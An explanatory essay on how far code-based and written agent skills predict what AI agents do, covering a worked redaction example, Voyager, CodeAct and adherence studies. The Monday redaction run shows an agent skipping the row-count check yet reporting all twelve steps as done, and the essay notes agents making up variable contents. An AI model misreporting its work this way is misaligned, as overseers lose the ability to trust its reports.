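# Code skills and written skills as predictors of what AI agents do

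## Skills stored as code and skills written as instructions

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It is given a task, chooses an action such as opening a file or running a command, receives the result and chooses again, until it finishes or reaches a limit on time or money. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles the model's input text on each turn (the context), executes its actions and returns the results. The ordered record of actions and results is called a trajectory. *AgentSpy* (2026), a paper on making agents easier to monitor, reproduces parts of a fifteen-step trajectory in which an agent checks the citations in a bibliography. The agent first opens a stored guide to managing citations, and at the sixth step it turns to a Google Scholar script that comes with the guide.

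That guide is a skill, meaning a stored procedure that an agent can reuse in later tasks. Without one, an agent that has fixed the same kind of bug a hundred times works out its approach to the next one from scratch. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), distinguishes skills from tools, plans and memories. A tool is a single operation with a fixed interface, a plan serves one task and is then discarded, and a memory of past events records what happened rather than how to act. The survey defines a skill as S = (C, π, T, R). C is the condition under which the skill applies, π is the policy that picks the next action given what the agent has seen so far, T determines when the skill has finished, and R is the interface, with a name, parameters and a return type. Under this definition, π can be a program or a page of English, and that choice affects a good deal how well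 a reader can predict what the agent will do.

### Two forms, and the package that mixes them

A code skill stores a procedure as a program. The agent makes a skill call, which names the program and supplies its input values (arguments). The computer runs the program and gives the agent a return value, which may be an error message. If one function or script runs the whole procedure, it is the skill's entry point. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, stores its skills as JavaScript functions, and CodeAct has agents act by writing Python. A written skill stores the procedure as natural-language text, and the model reads it and carries out each step itself.

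Jiang and colleagues describe a trade-off between the two kinds of skill. A code skill gives the same outputs for the same inputs, so ordinary tests apply, but it breaks when the systems it depends on change. A written skill is easy to write and inspect, but it can be interpreted in more than one way. *Authoring Agent Skills* (Destefanis, 2026) calls a skill "inert text until a model reads it", so the skill's author can only test the text and the model together, over several runs, and report a pass rate. Destefanis makes an exception for any script that comes with the skill, which a programmer can test like other code.

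Most skills that people share today are skill packages, folders built around a file named SKILL.md. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, devised the format and released it as an open standard in December 2025. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires two fields at the top of the file: a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024, which should cover what the skill does and when to use it. The instructions follow, in any format the author likes. The folder may also hold scripts, reference documents, and assets such as templates.

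An agent loads a skill in stages. At startup the harness puts only the name and description of every installed skill into the context, which takes about 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or a piece of one). If the agent judges from the description that a skill fits the task, it loads the whole SKILL.md file, which the specification recommends keeping under 5,000 tokens. It opens other files only when it needs them. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) gives the example of a PDF skill. Claude sees the description, runs a command to read SKILL.md, chooses to read a second file on filling in forms, and then carries out the user's request. The skill also includes a Python script that extracts the fields from a form, and Claude can run it without reading the script or the PDF into its context.

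One package can contain both code and written instructions. Anthropic's *Skill authoring best practices* advises choosing between them by how fragile the task is. It recommends general directions in prose for a code review, where the right approach depends on the code, and one exact command for a database migration, with an instruction not to change it. The guide also advises making clear whether the agent should execute a script or read it as reference. This matters because a script that the agent reads and imitates serves as a written skill for that run.

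In practice, most skills are mainly prose. *From Registry to Repository* (Gao, Baltes and colleagues, 2026) examined skills from a public registry and from people's own code repositories. Only 14.4% of the registry skills and 8.4% of the repository skills had a scripts folder, although some skills without one include code snippets in the SKILL.md file.

### What it means to predict behavior from a skill

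People read stored skills to learn what an agent will do, and they edit or delete them to change it. Anthropic tells users to read a skill's files before installing it from a less trusted source. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) says that one advantage of skills is that people can revise them without retraining the model. Gao and colleagues followed 16,244 software-engineering skills in people's own repositories and found that 58.8% had at least one later change within a year. They also point out that an agent tends to act on outdated documentation, whereas a human reader can notice the problem and work around it. Reading and editing skills for these purposes is useful only to the extent that the skills predict what the agent does.

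Here, a skill predicts behavior to the extent that a reader who has the skill and the task can state the agent's trajectory in advance. A reader may be able to predict everything a function will do once called but have little idea whether the agent will call it.

A skill can predict an agent's behavior well even when the task fails, because the agent may faithfully follow a bad procedure. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) examines failures that skills cause, for instance when a skill's assumptions do not match the task. Its sample skill includes the instruction to run the full test suite and fix all failures. In a project where a dozen tests had been failing for years, an agent that followed this skill might spend its whole run on them, and a reader of the skill could have predicted that. An agent can also ignore its instructions and succeed. *Trajectory-Guided Fault Localization for Agent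 Skill Evolution* (2026) adds that a successful run may contain mistakes from which the agent later recovered. Completion rates are therefore weak evidence of how well a skill predicts behavior. Comparing trajectories with the skill gives better evidence, for example by measuring adherence, the share of a skill's applicable requirements that a trajectory satisfies.

Even a trajectory doesn't always show whether an agent followed a skill. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) distinguishes the stored skill, the skill as it takes part in a particular run, and the resulting behavior. In Anthropic's PDF example, the record of Claude opening two files proves that it loaded the instructions, but not that it carried them out. In an example from Anthropic's authoring guide, an agent writes the query for a regional sales report and forgets to exclude test accounts, even though its skill includes a rule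 about them.

*Trajectory-Guided Fault Localization for Agent Skill Evolution* claims that nobody can observe a written skill's deficiency from its content alone, because the agent decides whether and how to follow each instruction. This seems too strong as a general rule, since a reader can see that a step is missing or that a file path is wrong. It is also much less true of code, where a competent reader can often find the bug and say what it will do. Badhe and colleagues make a similar distinction between the formats. Static analysis, which examines a program without running it, can check some properties of a code skill in advance, and they list no such check for natural-language instructions. They also know of no format, code or prose, that verifies beforehand the conditions under which an agent will pick up a skill.

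### The stages between a skill and its effect

Four things have to happen before a stored skill has its intended effect. The agent calls the skill or loads it. It chooses the arguments. The procedure runs. Finally the agent reads the result and acts on it. (A written skill has no formal arguments, but the agent has to settle the same questions while it works.)

Take a company whose agent uploads customer files to an outside service and must remove personal data from them first. As a code skill, the procedure could be this short Python function:

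```python
import pandas as pd

def redact(path, columns):
    table = pd.read_csv(path)
    missing = [c for c in columns if c not in table]
    if missing:
        return f"Error: no such columns: {missing}"
    table[columns] = "[removed]"
    new_path = path.replace(".csv", "_redacted.csv")
    table.to_csv(new_path, index=False)
    return f"{len(table)} rows written to {new_path}"
```

The agent supplies the location of the file and a list of columns. The function overwrites those columns, saves the result as a new file and returns a line of text with the number of rows and the new file's name. As a written skill, the same job could be a SKILL.md file with twelve steps:

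1. Find the customer file that the user wants to upload.
2. Copy it, and work only on the copy.
3. Read the header row and pick out the columns that hold personal data.
4. Replace every customer name with "[removed]".
5. Do the same for email addresses.
6. Do the same for telephone numbers.
7. Do the same for postal addresses.
8. Do the same for dates of birth.
9. Do the same for any other column picked out in step 3.
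10. Check that the copy has as many rows as the original.
11. Save the copy with "redacted" in its name.
12. Report the number of rows and the name of the new file.

Now put a probability on each stage. These numbers are invented, and multiplying them assumes that the stages are independent of one another.

| Stage | Written skill | Code skill |
|---|---|---|
| The agent loads or calls the skill | 0.90 | 0.90 |
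| The agent chooses the right arguments | (part of the steps) | 0.95 |
| The procedure runs as stored | 0.97 for each of 12 steps, 0.69 in all | 0.999 |
| The agent reads the result correctly | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Everything goes as stored | 0.61 | 0.83 |

On these numbers, a forecast that the agent will follow the stored procedure exactly would be right about 61% of the time for the written skill (0.90 × 0.97¹² × 0.97 ≈ 0.61) and about 83% of the time for the code skill (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.999 × 0.97 ≈ 0.83).

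Nearly all of the code form's remaining risk lies outside the code. Even if the function never failed, the total would rise by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The agent may never call the function, or may call it on the wrong file. It may leave the date-of-birth column off the list, and the function will still report success because every column it received exists. Or it may call the function correctly and then upload the original file instead of the new one. Nobody can tell how often these errors happen by reading the function.

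The advantage of code comes from ten of the twelve steps, which together have a probability of 0.74 in prose and 0.999 in code. The other two, finding the file (step 1) and picking the columns (step 3), are judgments that the agent still has to make when it chooses the function's two arguments. The difference there is small, since two written steps at 0.97 each give 0.94 and choosing the arguments has a probability of 0.95. To match the function, the agent would have to follow each of the twelve written steps with a probability of about 0.996. Each added step makes a written skill less reliable, and people tend to make written skills longer. Among the locally written and later edited skills that Gao and colleagues classified by hand, 38.4% had changes to the prescribed workflow, mostly extra steps. A thirteenth step at 0.97 would lower the redaction skill's probability from 0.61 to 0.59.

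The 0.90 that both forms share is the easiest factor to change. Destefanis notes that a user can also invoke a skill by name, so the model doesn't have to decide whether to use it. Setting that factor to 1 raises the written form to 0.67 and the code form to 0.92.

Two of the assumptions are questionable, and one is the all-or-nothing standard. When the agent loads the written skill, it follows 97% of the steps on average, and for many jobs a forecast that is right about 97% of the steps would be very good. It may not be good enough for redaction, where one skipped step can send every customer's telephone number to a stranger.

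The assumption of independence is the more serious one. An agent that skips step 5 because its context is crowded, or because it takes a shortcut, will probably skip other steps too. If lapses cluster like this, more runs are perfect than the multiplication suggests, and the bad runs miss more steps. In the extreme case, the agent either follows all twelve steps or fails to follow the skill at all, and the probability of a clean run through them is 0.97. The figure for the written form is then 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.97 ≈ 0.85, slightly above that of the function, which still carries a separate risk of wrong arguments. Real agents presumably fall somewhere between independence and this extreme, and only repeated runs of the same skill can show where.

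## How a code skill is built, called and run

A programmer could have written the redaction function, but agents also write code skills for themselves. The best-known early example is Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, a video game in which players dig up raw materials and turn them into tools. Wang, Xie and colleagues (*Voyager*, 2023) built the agent on OpenAI's GPT-4 and never retrained the model. Instead, the agent stored what it learned in its library of functions.

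### How Voyager writes, checks and stores a function

In response to one prompt, GPT-4 proposes a task, such as crafting a stone shovel, based partly on what the agent has already managed to do. A second prompt gives GPT-4 the task, the agent's inventory and surroundings, any relevant functions from the library, and some basic functions that the researchers wrote (for example, to mine a block, craft an item or explore in one direction). GPT-4 then writes a plan, followed by a new JavaScript function.

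The function runs in the game immediately, and GPT-4 gets back the game's messages and any error from the JavaScript interpreter. In the shovel example, a game message showed that the agent needed two more planks to make a stick, so GPT-4 added lines that collect wood and craft planks first. In another case, GPT-4 tried to craft an acacia axe, which doesn't exist in Minecraft, and switched to a wooden axe after the error.

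GPT-4, prompted separately as a critic, then judges whether the agent completed the task. It sees the task and the agent's state after the run, mainly the inventory, but not the code. If the agent failed, the critic says what to do differently, and GPT-4 revises the function. If the task is still incomplete after four rounds, the agent moves on to another.

Once the critic approves the function, GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, describes it in at most six sentences. Another model turns the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for texts with similar meanings, and Voyager stores the function in its library under that embedding. For a later task, GPT-3.5 writes general advice on how to do it. Voyager embeds the advice together with the latest game feedback, fetches the five functions whose descriptions have the closest embeddings, and adds their source code to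 the prompt for writing the next function.

This worked very well by the standards of 2023. Within 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the agents the researchers compared it with. It was also the only one to make a diamond tool, though in just one of three runs. To test the library, the researchers emptied the agent's inventory, moved it to a new world and set four unfamiliar tasks, with three attempts at each. With the library, Voyager completed all twelve attempts and averaged 18 to 21 rounds, depending on the task. Without it, the agent completed eleven and averaged 26 to 36 rounds. On these tasks the stored functions mostly saved time, although three attempts per task is a small sample.

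The paper's appendix prints five of the stored functions. One makes wooden planks. It checks the inventory for a log and mines one if there is none. But it doesn't check the inventory again after mining, so the variable for the log type stays empty, and the function then tries to craft planks of an undefined type. A reader can predict from the code that the function will fail when the agent starts without logs, and that a second call will get past this point because the log from the first call is now in the inventory. The critic presumably approved the function after a run that began with a log in the inventory.

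Another function mines up to ten nearby blocks of a stone called cobbled deepslate, then gives a message saying it mined ten, even if it mined fewer. Here too, the code is a better guide than the message to what the function does.

Voyager's prompt also requires each function to take the game character as its only argument, so quantities are written into the code. Three of the five printed functions have a quantity in their name (ten blocks, five pieces of iron, five fish). This makes the functions easier to predict, since there are no other arguments to guess. It also makes them less reusable, because an agent that needs seven pieces of iron has to write something new.

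### Code as an agent's ordinary way of acting

Most agents act by writing a short message in JSON, a text format for data, that names a tool and its arguments. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024, a different team from Voyager's) presents CodeAct, a method in which the agent writes a snippet of Python instead. An interpreter runs the snippet and returns its output, or the error, as the model's next input. One snippet can loop over a list, keep intermediate results in variables and pass one tool's output to another, while a JSON agent would need a separate call for each step.

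The researchers compared code, JSON and plain text as action formats on 82 tasks that usually require several tools. The best model, a version of GPT-4 from late 2023, solved 74.4% of the tasks with code, 53.7% with text and 52.4% with JSON. It also took about two fewer turns per task with code. Code was the best format, or tied for best, for 12 of the 17 models. The weaker models gained less, and some did worse with code. Claude Instant, for example, solved 20.7% with code and 31.7% with JSON. The researchers also warn that an agent may make up the content of a variable instead of printing it, which produces no error message.

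Code actions have since spread to commercial agents, many of which reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. In Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, each connected tool appears to the agent as a code file. The agent opens only the files it needs and writes a program that calls those tools, which in one example cuts the input from 150,000 tokens to 2,000. Cloudflare's *Code Mode* takes a similar approach with TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with declared types. Anthropic also suggests that agents save working code as functions and add a SKILL.md file, building up something close to Voyager's library. It warns that agent-written code must run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the code can reach.

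Even so, *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) reports that JSON calls remain the dominant interface in deployed agents. The paper's own test favors code, at least for newer models. On 309 tasks from a standard tool-calling benchmark, code matched or beat JSON for 11 of 14 models, with gains of up to 10.6 percentage points. The functions in this test only recorded their arguments, so the result shows whether models write the right calls, but not what happens when real tools return real data.

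### New code around stored functions

In Voyager and CodeAct, the model writes a new program that may call existing functions. Voyager's prompt tells GPT-4 to reuse the functions it sees as much as possible, but GPT-4 can also copy a few lines from one or ignore them all. CodeAct has no skill library. Its nearest equivalent is the set of tools that the researchers wrote for each group of tasks. A person can read the stored functions and tools before a run, but the new program does not exist until the agent writes it, and by default the harness executes it immediately.

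Suppose that the company's agent can write Python and has both the `redact` function and an `upload` function. It might write this:

```python
for file in ["march.csv", "april.csv"]:
    redact(file, ["name", "email", "phone"])
    upload(file)
```

The script calls `redact` correctly both times and then uploads the two original files, which still contain all the customers' names and telephone numbers. The stored function behaves as a reader would have predicted. Its author could prevent this leak by putting the upload inside `redact`, but the function would then suit only one job.

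*Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026) gives some evidence of how often new code goes wrong. Rai gave three open-weight models 119 tasks in a simulated office with 42 tools, and had them write scripts that call the tools. In one condition he described what each tool returns, with field names and types, and in the other he told the models only that the tool returns a dictionary or a list. Without the descriptions, success fell from 89.1% to 66.4% for Gemma and from 55.5% to 16.0% for Nemotron. Qwen, the strongest of the three, barely changed (99.2% to 97.5%). The tools were identical, so the losses must come from how the models used them. Rai wrote the descriptions by hand and ran fairly small models, so the size of the effect may not carry over to larger ones.

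Patel and colleagues found a more basic failure, in which GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini often wrote the escape code `\n` where their scripts needed an actual line break. Python rejected these scripts with a syntax error, and the three models scored 20 to 27 points lower with code than with JSON. The rejected scripts never called the stored functions, so the quality of those functions made no difference.

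Jiang and colleagues argue that a verified skill is more reliable than an improvised plan for the same reason that a tested library function is more reliable than code written on the spot. That seems right, but a single run of a code-writing agent includes both stored functions and newly written code. How well a reader can predict the run depends on how much of the work happens inside the stored functions.

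### What a fixed program settles, and what it leaves open

When a program calls `redact` with a path and a list of columns, the function runs its steps in a fixed order, and it stops before writing anything if a column is missing. It can't start skipping rows after the first 5,000 or leave postal addresses in because they look harmless. Someone who reads the twelve written steps can't count on an agent to follow them this reliably.

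But the program doesn't control the environment it runs in, and its result can vary for several reasons. Some apply to `redact` as written and others to plausible variants of it.

| Source of variation | Example |
|---|---|
| State of the machine | Someone has edited the customer file since yesterday, or `redact` replaces an older copy that a colleague still needed |
| Network services | A variant that also uploads the file meets a time-out or an expired login |
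| Changed interfaces | The system that exports the customer files renames `email` to `email_address` |
| Randomness | A variant that spot-checks ten random rows finds a problem in one run and misses it in the next |
| Dependency versions | Since version 2.0, the pandas library has read the word "None" as an empty cell, so the same file can produce a different copy |
| Calls to a language model | A variant that asks a model which columns hold personal data gets a different list on another day |

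Some of these changes are easy to notice. If the `email` column has a new name, `redact` returns an error. But if the export system adds a column called `mobile`, the function copies every number in it into the "redacted" file and reports success, so someone who expects an error may miss the problem.

Voyager's functions depend even more on their surroundings. The function that fills a bucket explores in a fixed direction for up to 60 seconds and stops if it finds no water, so the outcome depends on where the character is standing. The fishing function repeats its search until it finds water, with no limit on tries. In a large enough desert it might never finish, although Voyager's prompt forbids infinite loops.

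A code skill that calls a language model has some of the uncertainty of a written skill, but that uncertainty is confined to the model's answer. Someone reading the code can see when the program calls the model and what it does with the answer. For example, the code can reject any column name that isn't in the file and always redact names and email addresses, whatever the model returns. The reader can't predict the exact list of redacted columns, but knows some of the columns that will be on it.

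People can remove some of this variation in advance, for example by having a package require an exact version of pandas or by fixing the starting value of a program's random number generator. They can't control what next month's customer file will contain or how another company's server will respond.

### What reading, tests and static analysis can establish

Reading the code is the easiest check, and it is safer than relying on the description, which may leave things out. In `redact`, it reveals two problems. The function makes the new file name by replacing `.csv` with `_redacted.csv`. If the original is called `customers.CSV`, the capitals prevent a match, so the name stays the same and the function overwrites the only complete copy of the customer data. If the list of columns is empty, the function finds no missing columns, redacts nothing, and saves the full data under a name ending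 in `_redacted.csv`.

Pandas also causes some surprising behavior that isn't visible in the text of `redact`, and few readers will check pandas itself. If a file has two columns headed `email`, pandas renames the second one `email.1`, and `redact` leaves it untouched when the agent asks only for `email`. If a column holds account numbers such as 00417, pandas normally reads them as numbers and writes 417 back.

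A unit test runs a function on a small input and checks the result against the expected one. For `redact`, a programmer could make a file with three invented customers and check that the chosen columns contain only "[removed]", the other columns and the original file haven't changed, and a request for a nonexistent column returns an error. Since the function involves no randomness, one run of each test is enough for a given machine and version of pandas, whereas testing a written skill takes several runs.

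Tests cover only the inputs someone tried. All of these checks would pass on `customers.csv`, and the function would still destroy `customers.CSV`. A file with twenty columns allows over a million lists of columns, and no one will test them all. A handful of tests is enough only because a single line of code treats every column alike, which the tester knows from reading it. Tests of code that uses an outside service often replace the service with a stand-in, and those tests keep passing after the real service has changed.

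Voyager's check is weaker than a unit test, though Badhe and colleagues list it as one in their survey. Wang and colleagues describe a model, the critic, that judges the game state after a single run. The critic can be wrong (it sometimes didn't accept spider string as proof that the agent had beaten a spider), and its judgment covers only the situation in which that run began. Still, Voyager found 73% fewer items without the critic.

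Static analysis can confirm that the syntax of `redact` is valid and that pandas has functions called `read_csv` and `to_csv`. If the author declares that `columns` must be a list, a type checker will flag any program that passes the single word `"email"` instead. Such tools sometimes catch errors that people miss. In strict mode, TypeScript's checker would flag the faulty line in Voyager's plank function without starting Minecraft, because the variable for the type of log can be undefined at that point.

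Analyzers can also miss what a function does. A scan of `redact` for networking libraries would find none, yet the function will make a request over the internet if the agent passes it a web address, because `read_csv` accepts those too. No tool can work out, for every possible program, whether it will finish, so an analyzer has to miss some faults or flag some correct code.

Badhe and colleagues also mention formal proofs, which can cover every input. An attempt to prove that `redact` never overwrites the file it reads would fail and expose the problem with `.CSV`. But a proof covers only the stated property, and it depends on assumptions about pandas and the file system.

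All of these checks can take place long before a run, so they don't cover the code that the agent writes during it. A harness could still analyze each new script before executing it. Rai notes that typed descriptions of the tools make such a check possible, and leaves it for future work. It would catch calls to functions that don't exist and arguments of the wrong type. The script that uploads the original customer files would pass, because `march.csv` is a valid file to upload.

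## How written instructions become actions, and how runs differ

When an agent calls `redact`, the Python interpreter runs each line in turn, and the model plays no part until the function returns. With a written skill, the harness instead adds the body of SKILL.md to the context, and the model chooses each action by reading that text alongside the user's request and the results so far.

Nothing in the agent's loop tracks which of the twelve redaction steps the agent has reached, and the harness doesn't compare an action with the skill before executing it. A company can block some actions, for example through permission settings, but it has to set those limits outside the skill's text. The model works out from the record which steps it has done, what the next one means for the file at hand and how to carry it out. It also decides when the job is finished. According to *Agent Skills Can Be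 Harmful*, a loaded skill can influence all of this, including the agent's planning, its edits and its decision to stop. The skill's text makes some actions more likely but doesn't guarantee any of them.

In *Skillware*, Fan and Lan (2026) treat skills as a new kind of software. They write that skill text guides execution but lacks the grammar and determinism of a programming language, and that its meaning in a given run depends on the task, model, context, tools, permissions and state of the environment.

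*An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where the same skills led to different results with different models. The case comes from SkillsBench, a benchmark of 87 tasks with skills and automatic graders. The task is to schedule exams by any suitable method, and its skills favor integer programming, an exact search over whole-number choices. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, working in OpenAI's Codex harness, solved the task in all three runs without the skills and ran out of time in all three runs with them. In one of the runs with skills, it left some coefficients out of the formula, corrected them, and spent its remaining time debugging the search. GPT-5.5 passed all three runs with the same skills in the same harness. When its solver process died in one run, it switched from integer programming to a heuristic method, kept a workable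 schedule and checked the files before finishing.

Cheng and colleagues tested nine pairings of model and harness and found 32 tasks on which the same skills raised the pass rate in one pairing and lowered it in another. Some of these reversals are probably due to chance. With three runs per condition, a single run changes a task's pass rate by 33 percentage points, and each task had nine chances to show a gain or a loss.

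### Two runs of the redaction skill

Suppose the company's agent applies the twelve-step skill to the same file on Monday and again on Tuesday. The file has 4,812 rows and the columns `id`, `name`, `email`, `phone`, `address`, `birth_date` and `notes`. Support staff use the `notes` column for remarks about each customer.

On Monday the agent prints the header row, picks the five columns from `name` to `birth_date`, and writes a short script that overwrites them. It saves the copy and reports that it has completed all twelve steps on 4,812 rows. On Tuesday the agent prints the header and a few rows to see how the dates look. One note reads "ask for Maria, 555-0142". The agent adds `notes` to its list, overwrites six columns, compares the row counts of the copy and the original, and sends the same report as on Monday.

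The two reports match, but Monday's copy still contains every telephone number that staff typed into the notes. Whether Monday's run followed the skill is debatable. Under step 3, the agent picks columns after reading the header row, and the word `notes` doesn't suggest personal data. But step 6 covers telephone numbers and isn't limited to one column. The agent also clearly erred on Monday by skipping the comparison in step 10 and reporting the step as done.

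An agent that calls `redact` faces the same choice about `notes`, but a reader of the trajectory can easily see what it chose by checking whether `notes` is in the call's list. With the written skill, that choice may be anywhere in the commands the agent wrote.

On Monday the agent carried out steps 4 to 8 with a single script, so those steps succeeded or failed together, whereas the earlier calculation gave each written step its own 0.97 chance of success. Agents often combine steps this way, which is one reason to expect their lapses to cluster.

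### Checking a run against its instructions

In *Skill Coverage*, Tan, Huang and Sun (2026) developed a method for deciding whether a run followed its skill. They rewrite each testable instruction as a constraint of the form "when X, the agent shall do Y", adapted from a format for engineering requirements. For example, one constraint from a spreadsheet skill requires the agent to use Excel formulas when it adds calculated values. If a run never adds calculated values, the constraint is not covered and gets no verdict. Otherwise, the agent passes if it writes formulas into the workbook and fails if it computes the numbers in Python and pastes them in. An agent's claim that it complied doesn't count as evidence unless the constraint is about the final message itself.

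For the redaction skill, step 10 would become "when the agent has replaced the personal data, it shall check that the copy has as many rows as the original". Tuesday's run passes and Monday's fails, although their reports are identical. If a file had no dates of birth, the run would not cover the constraint from step 8. The dispute over `notes` remains but comes earlier, because whoever writes the constraint for step 6 has to decide whether it applies to the chosen columns or to the whole file.

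Tan and colleagues had a language model extract candidate constraints from the SkillsBench skills. People then checked the candidates against the original text, discarded background remarks and split compound instructions, which left 4,283 constraints from 202 skills. Two people independently labeled the same 359 pairs of constraint and trajectory as not covered, pass or fail, and agreed on 95.5% of them. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which judged all the remaining pairs, matched the human labels on 81.9%, so the results contain a fair amount of judging error.

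The researchers applied the method to five agents, which each attempted the 87 tasks three times. On average, the runs covered 39% to 46% of the constraints, depending on the agent. More than half of a skill's instructions therefore went unused on a typical task, and a reader who wants to predict a run has to work out which ones will be used.

When a constraint applied, the agents satisfied it 73.3% of the time in runs that completed the task and 69.5% in runs that failed. A gap this small could come from the judge's errors, and for Claude Code with Opus 4.7 the rate was slightly higher in failed runs. These figures fit the view that completing a task is weak evidence of having followed the skill. *Skill Coverage* excludes constraints that a run never reaches, whereas *SIGIL* (2026), a method for compiling skills into code, counts instructions as failed if the run ends too early to satisfy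 them.

Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *Skill-Use*, building 177 tasks around 79 published skills. They dropped any requirement that a strong model would meet without seeing the skill, which left an average of 4.8 requirements per task. One example is limiting requests per user at the skill's own threshold, where common practice might limit them per IP address. They ran eight models in two harnesses, Claude Code and Codex, and scored the trajectories.

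Even when the agent had opened the skill, the best combinations of model and harness met only 64% of these requirements (weighted by importance), and the worst met 30%. The harness mattered a good deal for some models, such as GPT-5.5, which scored 63% in Claude Code and 49% in Codex.

This result differs from the roughly 70% in *Skill Coverage* partly because the two studies counted different instructions. Tan and colleagues included instructions that an agent would have satisfied anyway, while Han and colleagues tried to remove them. The lower figure is more useful to someone writing a skill to change what an agent does.

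Han and colleagues also found that agents respect prohibitions more reliably than they complete procedures. Adherence was highest for skills about file processing, databases and data science, which tend to name a specific tool or format. It was lower for business analysis and software architecture, where much of the work is open-ended planning. With security and compliance skills, agents followed the prescribed steps reasonably well but had their worst record on forbidden actions, a concern for anyone relying on a written redaction skill.

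One possible explanation for the low scores is that the agent opens the skill too late or loses sight of it. To test the effect of loading, Han and colleagues put the whole skill into the agent's initial instructions. This made agents more likely to recognize that the skill applied, but it hardly changed how well they followed it. Ying, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSkillEval*, saw a similar pattern with published skills for making slides, posters, charts, reports and web pages. They told the agent explicitly to use a particular skill, broke the skill into steps, and had a model label each step as followed, skipped or contradicted. Agents that had read the skill still skipped steps and sometimes contradicted them. (Some departures are sensible, since an agent may notice that an instruction is wrong.)

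Following a skill halfway may be worse than not having it. Han and colleagues took the 779 Claude Code runs in which an agent opened the right skill and paired each with a run of the same model on the same task without any skills. The runs that followed their skill closely completed more tasks than their counterparts, and those with a combined score below about 0.5 for following it completed fewer. The researchers suggest that the agent commits to an unfamiliar tool or format and then doesn't finish applying it. That is plausible, but a run that goes wrong for an unrelated reason will also tend to score badly on both following the skill and completing the task.

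The 0.97 per step in the redaction example looks high compared with these measurements. At 0.7 per step, an agent would complete twelve independent steps without a lapse about once in seventy runs. But the comparison is unfair because Han and colleagues would probably have screened out steps 4 and 5. An agent asked to remove personal data will replace names and email addresses whether or not it has read those steps. The steps at risk are the ones an agent wouldn't think of by itself, such as comparing the row counts.

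### Why two runs of the same agent differ

A language model normally draws each token at random from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If two runs differ at an early step, the model then reads different results in each, which makes further differences likely. Setting the temperature to zero should remove this randomness, but *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026), a study of web-browsing agents, points out that outputs still vary at a fixed temperature because of how hardware distributes the computation.

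*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) cites earlier work in which question-answering agents produced between 2.0 and 4.2 distinct sequences of actions per ten runs, and less consistent agents failed more often. Its own experiment gave agents 19 tasks with simulated tools that always return the same result for the same call, so any variation had to come from the model. *Skill Roulette* (2026), a paper on how often agents invoke skills, reports that agents in this experiment who used their tools in a consistent order tended to get the task right, while consistency in the arguments they passed to the tools had no significant link to correctness. These agents worked without skills, so the study shows how much agents vary in general but not whether a written procedure makes them more consistent.

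Agents' behavior varies more between runs on some tasks than on others. *ContractBench* (2026) ran its agents at temperature zero in an environment with a simulated clock and controlled randomness. Eight tasks accounted for most of the differences between runs, and the other 25 came out essentially the same each time. The variable tasks required agents to make decisions about timing, such as how long to wait after a service refused a request for coming too soon. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a reader could learn which steps of a skill are likely to vary between runs and predict the rest fairly safely.

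Averages hide much of the variation between runs. *MMG2Skill* (2026) repeated a full set of experiments with three models, and the average score for each combination of model, method and subject moved by only about two percentage points. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* explains that two sets of runs can have nearly the same success rate but disagree on many individual tasks. A company that redacts a thousand files a month might therefore forecast its total number of failures quite well without being able to tell whether a particular file will be one of them.

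### One package, three trials

Liu, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured this variation for skill packages in *Self-Evolving Skills via Surrogate-Guided Solve-and-Reproduce*. Their method, reSolve, has an agent write a package for one task and then tests whether another agent can repeat the success.

reSolve starts with an agent that receives the task, the task's files and a human-written package. The agent works on the task and writes what it learned into a package of its own. reSolve freezes that package, discards the rest of the session and gives the original files and the new package to a fresh agent running the same model. A hidden grader reports only whether the result is fully correct. If it isn't, another model writes its own checks, without access to the grader's tests, and describes what went wrong. reSolve revises the most promising packages and tries again. It begins with four candidates,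 evaluates at most twelve per task, and stops when one passes.

Liu and colleagues applied reSolve to 86 SkillsBench tasks with the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They then ran three new trials of each task under each condition, with up to 30 minutes and 80 agent steps per trial. The average score was 30.6% without a skill, 60.1% with the human-written packages and 74.9% with reSolve. The reSolve score has a built-in advantage because the researchers kept the human-written package's trials for any task where the evolved package did no better, so the table below also lists the evolved packages by themselves. Each row covers 258 trials, and a task has mixed results if the agent passed one or two of its three trials.

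| Condition | Fully correct | Completed but wrong | Time-out or other error | Tasks with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without a skill | 72 | 160 | 26 | 27 |
| Agent with human-written package | 148 | 93 | 17 | 22 |
| Agent with evolved package | 169 | 76 | 13 | 21 |
| Saved script, no agent | 177 | 76 | 5 | 3 |
| Better of human-written and evolved package | 188 | 57 | 13 | 12 |

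Of the 85 tasks with at least two recorded scores, 20 scored differently between trials even though the package and environment were the same. With the evolved packages, 76 of the 89 unsuccessful trials ran to completion and produced output that the grader rejected, so an operator watching for crashes and time-outs would have missed them.

All 77 packages that reSolve kept contained at least one executable file, but an agent using an evolved package still had mixed results on 21 tasks, almost as many as with the human-written packages. Including a script did little to make results more consistent when an agent decided what to do with it.

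Liu and colleagues traced several of these differences to specific decisions:

- In a task about detecting gravitational waves, two trials read the package and put its recipe into one script, and both passed. The agent in the remaining trial found the same package but tried several models of the wave, assembled the results by hand from separate runs and got the wrong values.
- In a scheduling task, the agent ran the supplied solver, which by itself gives a correct answer. It then continued with a "repair" that replaced the solver's work, and the trial failed.
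- In an earthquake task, an agent joined two file searches so that the second would run only if the first succeeded. The first one failed, so the agent never looked in the folder that held the skill. The two trials that found the solver passed.
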